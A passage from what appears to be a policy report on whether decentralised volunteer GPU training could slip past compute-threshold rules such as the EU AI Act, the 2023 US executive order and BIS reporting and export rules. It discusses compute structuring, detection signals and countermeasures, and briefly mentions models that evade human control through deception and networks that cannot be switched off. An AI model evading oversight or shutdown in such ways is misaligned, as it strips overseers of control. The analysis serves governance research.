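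A US court has already accepted a similar argument in finance. The founders of bZx, a trading platform, transferred control of it to the Ooki DAO, a group whose members voted using digital tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the group, and in June 2023 a federal judge in California ruled that it counted as a "person" under commodities law and ordered it to pay about $640,000. The ruling offers limited support because nobody appeared to defend the group and the case concerned a different law. Still, it makes it risky to assume that a project can't be sued because no company runs it.

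The regulator in that case counted token holders as members if they had voted on how to run the platform. If courts treated a training protocol the same way, a participant who voted to start a run would face more legal risk than one who only lent a graphics card. An ordinary volunteer is unlikely to be liable under the EU's rules for providers or California's rules for developers. The most exposed volunteer would be one who helped organise the training and then published the weights under their own name, because that person comes close to meeting every part of the EU's definition of a provider.

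The AI Act's exception for personal, non-professional activity wouldn't protect that volunteer. It applies to deployers, who use an AI system, and not to providers, as the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 23* show.

So far this problem is hypothetical, because all the large projects have had identifiable organisers. A blockchain program coordinated the Consilience run, but Nous Research chose the training data and announced the run. A protocol becomes leaderless only if nobody identifiable makes the important decisions, and the people who design the first version have to make many of them.

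### When no notification arrives

A volunteer run that the Commission never hears about may still be legal, because it might be below 10^25 FLOP or the developers might never release the model in the EU. But the non-profit with the smaller run would probably break the law if it didn't notify the Commission, because its duty to do so begins when it knows the run will pass the threshold.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, if the European Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported, it can designate it as such. The Commission says it can then fine a provider that should have notified it, and that the provider's other duties date back to when the model met the condition for systemic risk.

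A company can train a model in secret, but a project that needs 280,000 volunteers has to advertise, so regulators could easily learn of the run. The project's website would probably give the number of parameters and a running count of tokens, as many existing projects do, and anyone could estimate the training compute by multiplying the two together and then by six. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, now has a complaint tool open to any person or organisation. The office also has a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

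The AI Office may find it harder to follow up. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). About 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 by the end of 2028. Even if it were plainly over the threshold, a mediocre model from a volunteer project would be a lower priority than the strongest models from large companies.

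The Commission could know exactly how much compute a leaderless protocol used to train a model and still have nobody to answer its requests. It might decide that the participants as a group were the provider and designate the model. Someone would then have to test the model, assess its risks and report incidents, and a fine wouldn't create an organisation able to do that.

A non-profit that wanted to obey the law could notify the Commission with one calculation and a short explanation. It could do this before training began and attach its argument that the model would be too weak to pose systemic risk. If the Commission agreed, the remaining systemic-risk duties would end.

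## Rules that watch clusters, cloud customers and chips

The EU and state laws rely on developers to add up their own training compute and report it honestly. Governments have also tried to learn about large training runs by asking who owns big clusters, who rents them and who buys the chips. The United States pursued this approach extensively under President Biden, then abandoned much of it.

### The 2023 executive order

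Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report.

Companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models" had to report their training plans, their security, who held the weights, and their safety test results. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

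The other report was about hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to disclose its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

- its machines were together in a single data centre;
- the network between them ran at more than 100 gigabits per second;
- its theoretical top speed was 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit training.

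The volunteer network of 280,000 newer graphics cards would have met none of the three conditions. Its machines are in people's homes, a typical home upload is about 1,700 times too slow, and the cards' combined peak of 8.4×10^18 FLOP/s is about a twelfth of the required computing speed. Even 770,000 cards would reach less than a quarter of that speed.

The threshold for models had no condition about location. It would have covered the larger volunteer run and missed the smaller one.

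The biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP was much easier to reach. Covenant-72B's training run used nearly five times that much, though on ordinary text, and the 280,000 cards would pass the threshold in about a day. Folding@home's own work wouldn't have counted, because simulating a protein isn't training a model. But people who already lend their computers to protein research might well join a project to train a biological model.

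### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. A survey like this works when the government already knows whom to ask. In September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

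Under the proposal, anyone in the United States who was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned to start one within six months, would have had to notify BIS every quarter. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. The requirement would also have applied to US citizens abroad and organisations formed under US law.

The proposal defined a company as including "any other organized group of persons", whether or not it made a profit. So the non-profit could not have avoided the rule by arguing that it isn't running a business, which is its best argument under EU law. If it was American and planned the larger run, it would have had to notify BIS before training began.

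It was less clear whether each volunteer would also have been "conducting" the run. BIS can't have intended that, because it expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that all the reports together would take 5,000 hours a year. If 770,000 American volunteers each spent one minute per quarter on a notification, they would spend ten times that.

BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. It dropped the requirement for a single data centre but raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. A company that linked several sites at that speed might have had to report them as one cluster, but home internet connections would still have been far too slow to qualify.

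The proposal drew objections, including Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), which criticised its use of compute thresholds. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from that November. Two months later, President Trump revoked the order the rule was meant to carry out.

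### Checks on cloud customers

A separate proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Biden's order also said that cloud companies should report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

The order's temporary test for those reports required a run to exceed 10^26 operations and to take place on a cluster that met all three hardware conditions. A run of any size on scattered machines would not have qualified.

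In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the reports on AI training until US allies adopted similar rules. This seems sensible, since customers could otherwise avoid being reported by renting computers in another country. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed with the aim in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that the measures would be ineffective.

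Home computers don't appear in a cloud company's records, so these checks would have covered only the rented part of a volunteer network. That part can be significant, since sahajBERT and Pluralis' public runs both used some rented machines. But an identity check on someone who rents one server doesn't reveal that the server is working with 280,000 other machines.

The identity checks come from a January 2021 order, so Trump's revocation of Biden's order didn't remove their original basis. But BIS doesn't seem to have finished the rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists no final version, although a tracking website is fairly weak evidence.

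### What applies in late 2026

The main federal hardware rules now in force are export controls, which restrict who can buy or use advanced American chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that lets BIS consider exports of certain chips to China case by case, if the exporter meets conditions that include checking customers and controlling remote access.

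A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This closes a gap that let Chinese companies use chips abroad that they couldn't import.

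The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers" that operate as a unified whole.

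By the same formula, the 280,000 home cards would score 134 million, 11 times the threshold. The rule wouldn't apply to them, because it covers data centres that serve particular foreign companies. It also requires a licence for chips, not a report about a training run. But it is a useful precedent for a hardware rule that adds up computing power across linked sites.

For the two volunteer runs, the federal rules and proposals compare like this:

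| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Smaller run (1.1×10^25 FLOP) | Larger run (just over 10^26 FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 order, model reports | Revoked | Not covered, unless the model is biological | Covered, if the organiser counts as a company |
| 2023 order, cluster reports | Revoked | Not covered | Not covered |
| Commerce's reporting rule | Proposed in 2024, before the revocation | Not covered | Covered, if the organiser is American |
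| Identity checks for cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, no final version listed | Foreign customers renting from US companies | The same |
| November 2026 export rule | In force | Not covered | Not covered |

### Whether decentralised training defeats these rules

The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a volunteer network could train a frontier model without compute-threshold reporting. He wrote the essay soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that would have required data centres to check any customer using enough compute to train a model the bill covered. Ball objects that when a check has a published threshold, people can also learn from it how to stay below the threshold.

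This problem, compute structuring, resembles splitting a large cash deposit so that each part is too small for the bank to report. Each cloud company would know about only its own part of the training run, and nobody would add up the parts.

Ball is right about rules that apply to one site or one customer account at a time. But the EU and California count the total compute used to train a model, however many sites share the work. A developer who split a run between several cloud companies would still have to notify the European Commission, though if it didn't, it would be less likely to be caught.

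When Ball wrote the essay, nobody knew whether training could work across data centres with different owners or on a mixture of chips. It has since worked on a small scale, in INTELLECT-1 and in Google DeepMind's tests with two generations of chips. Ball thought training was unlikely ever to resemble Folding@home, and the limits of home connections support that view.

Another of Ball's objections has held up better. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare them, efficient new models can be powerful and still fall below it. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is good evidence for this. The problem would exist even if every company trained its models in a single building.

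Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites researchers who are less worried. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, said that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate compute, said that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information about customers who rent from several providers.

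Erdil's conclusion still looks right for home computers. The point about a dozen companies is less helpful here, because a volunteer network has hundreds of thousands of owners. That point is reassuring only because volunteers are very unlikely to gather as much computing power as those companies.

Transformer suggested that hidden data centres could be detected because they would need huge amounts of new fibre-optic cable. Google DeepMind has since trained a fairly small model across four regions over modest network links, so cable construction is now a less reliable warning sign. Transformer also predicted that reinforcement learning would be easier to distribute, which INTELLECT-2 partly confirmed.

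Kryś and colleagues share more of Ball's concern. They think new training methods have made compute structuring much more feasible, and that customer checks and monitoring aren't improving fast enough. Monitoring which machines exchange large amounts of data might help, but cloud companies would have to share their findings. The researchers also warn that a network with no central coordinator might be impossible to switch off.

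Kryś and colleagues argue that compute still matters, because the new methods let developers use scattered chips but don't reduce the amount of computing they need, and large companies can adopt any method that works well. The estimates for volunteers strengthen this argument, because dividing a run among thousands of replicas probably increases the compute needed to reach a given quality. Kryś and colleagues add that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay far behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve. Models trained by home volunteers are far behind the frontier today.

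### What would reveal a volunteer run

Public recruitment would expose a training run on home computers before it started. Volunteers also leave, so the project would have to keep advertising for months.

Everyone who joins has to install the software, so a journalist or a government official could install it too and see what it did. Because each machine in a network like Agora holds only part of the model, one copy of the software might not reveal the model's full size. But volunteers would want to know what they were helping to build, and a project that refused to tell them would struggle to recruit.

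The software also has to contact a server, or at least other members' computers, to find work. If each group of 200 cards shared a model with 290 billion parameters, each card would upload about 1.45 GB whenever the groups merged their updates, even at 8 bits per number. Across 280,000 cards, that is about 400 terabytes per merge. Volunteers could send some of this data directly to each other, so the coordinator's own servers wouldn't necessarily carry it all.

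Finally, once the non-profit published the weights, anyone could check the number of parameters it had announced. This would be clear evidence, but it would come only when people could already download the model.

The physical signs that give away a data centre would be much less useful for detecting a volunteer network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how inspectors could look for high electricity use or for heat in infrared images. Its example is BLOOM, an open language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. If each of the 280,000 computers draws 200 watts for half the day, the network uses 672,000 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly 190 times as much. But each home uses only 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which wouldn't stand out on an electricity bill.

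Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, it was 95% accurate. But it needs detailed records from whoever runs the machines, and no cloud company has those records for home computers.

A regulator would therefore learn more from the project's website than from satellites or power meters. Deciding which projects deserve attention would be difficult, because plans are often much bigger than results. The number of tokens a project has processed so far is more informative than its announcements. Publicity is a less reliable signal for networks of servers, because they need far fewer participants than networks of home computers.

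Finding a run is easier than stopping one, unless a known non-profit distributes the work and a court can order it to stop.

### One owner with scattered hardware

A company or government that spreads its own chips over many sites doesn't need to recruit volunteers. It can keep the software private, require staff to stay silent and never release the weights. Its training run would lack almost all the signs that would expose a volunteer one, so investigators would depend on purchase records, insiders and inspections.

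*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that a well-funded developer could get around compute rules in this way. It recommends countermeasures including protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips and examining company accounts.

These countermeasures suit a single large buyer. Tracking chips would be much less useful against volunteers, because someone who buys one graphics card looks like any other customer.

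### Possible responses and what they would cost

One proposal is to put a meter in every AI chip to count the chip's operations. The extra circuits could be small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Making the meter tamper-proof is harder. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and another four years to get it into enough machines.

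Measuring a volunteer run would require meters in consumer cards, and even then one card's total would be weak evidence that its owner had taken part. The average volunteer in the larger run performs about 1.3×10^20 FLOP over 11 months. Someone who plays video games for four hours a day, with the card working at 10 teraFLOPS, performs over a third as much in that time. To distinguish the two, the meter would have to record what the card was doing and send the record to someone who could combine it with those from other cards. Monitoring millions of home computers this way would be a serious loss of privacy, and the older cards that many volunteers use would still have no meters.

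Kryś and colleagues suggest that regulators could focus export controls more on GPU memory speed and the equipment that links GPUs inside a server. This might make it harder to assemble powerful clusters from exported chips, but it would have little effect on people who train with ordinary gaming cards over home broadband. Any limit strict enough to affect them would also restrict common internet equipment, and would probably hinder university researchers before it hindered a determined volunteer project.

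Duties on the coordinator fit a volunteer network better. A law could require whoever starts a large run to register it, name a contact person and publish the numbers of parameters and tokens. This would be little work for a non-profit, which needs those numbers anyway. The EU's notification duty already requires part of this.

The drawbacks grow quickly if the law requires more. Checking every volunteer's identity would create a database of hundreds of thousands of people without improving the compute estimate. Requiring the coordinator to collect and inspect all the training data would remove one of decentralised training's main attractions, which is that people can contribute private data without handing it over. Extending the duties to anyone who publishes training software could make researchers responsible for runs they knew nothing about.

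Regulators could also base the rules on what a model can do. Commerce's proposed definition of a dual-use model included models that could substantially help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, could automate powerful cyberattacks, or could evade human control through deception. A rule based only on these abilities could cover a dangerous model that a compute threshold might miss because volunteers had built it from an existing open model with little additional compute.

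The drawback is that tests can't begin until there is a model to test. Ball asks how a cloud company is supposed to know a model's abilities before anyone has trained it, and a volunteer coordinator would have the same problem. A coordinator who intends to publish the weights has to finish the tests first. Good tests for weapons-related abilities need specialists, and a small group that couldn't afford them might decide not to release a harmless model.

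Government testers could reduce that cost. The UK's AI Security Institute already evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers, and a similar service could test models from volunteer projects. Compute would still help decide which projects to contact early, while the test results would determine whether a model needed further safeguards.

None of these duties would work well for a protocol with no identifiable organiser. For that case, the most practical suggestion is that governments should prepare for powerful AI to become widely available, and Ball largely agrees with Kryś and colleagues on this. If a volunteer model trailed the frontier by a year or two, governments would have some time to prepare, because they could study the same abilities in companies' models first.
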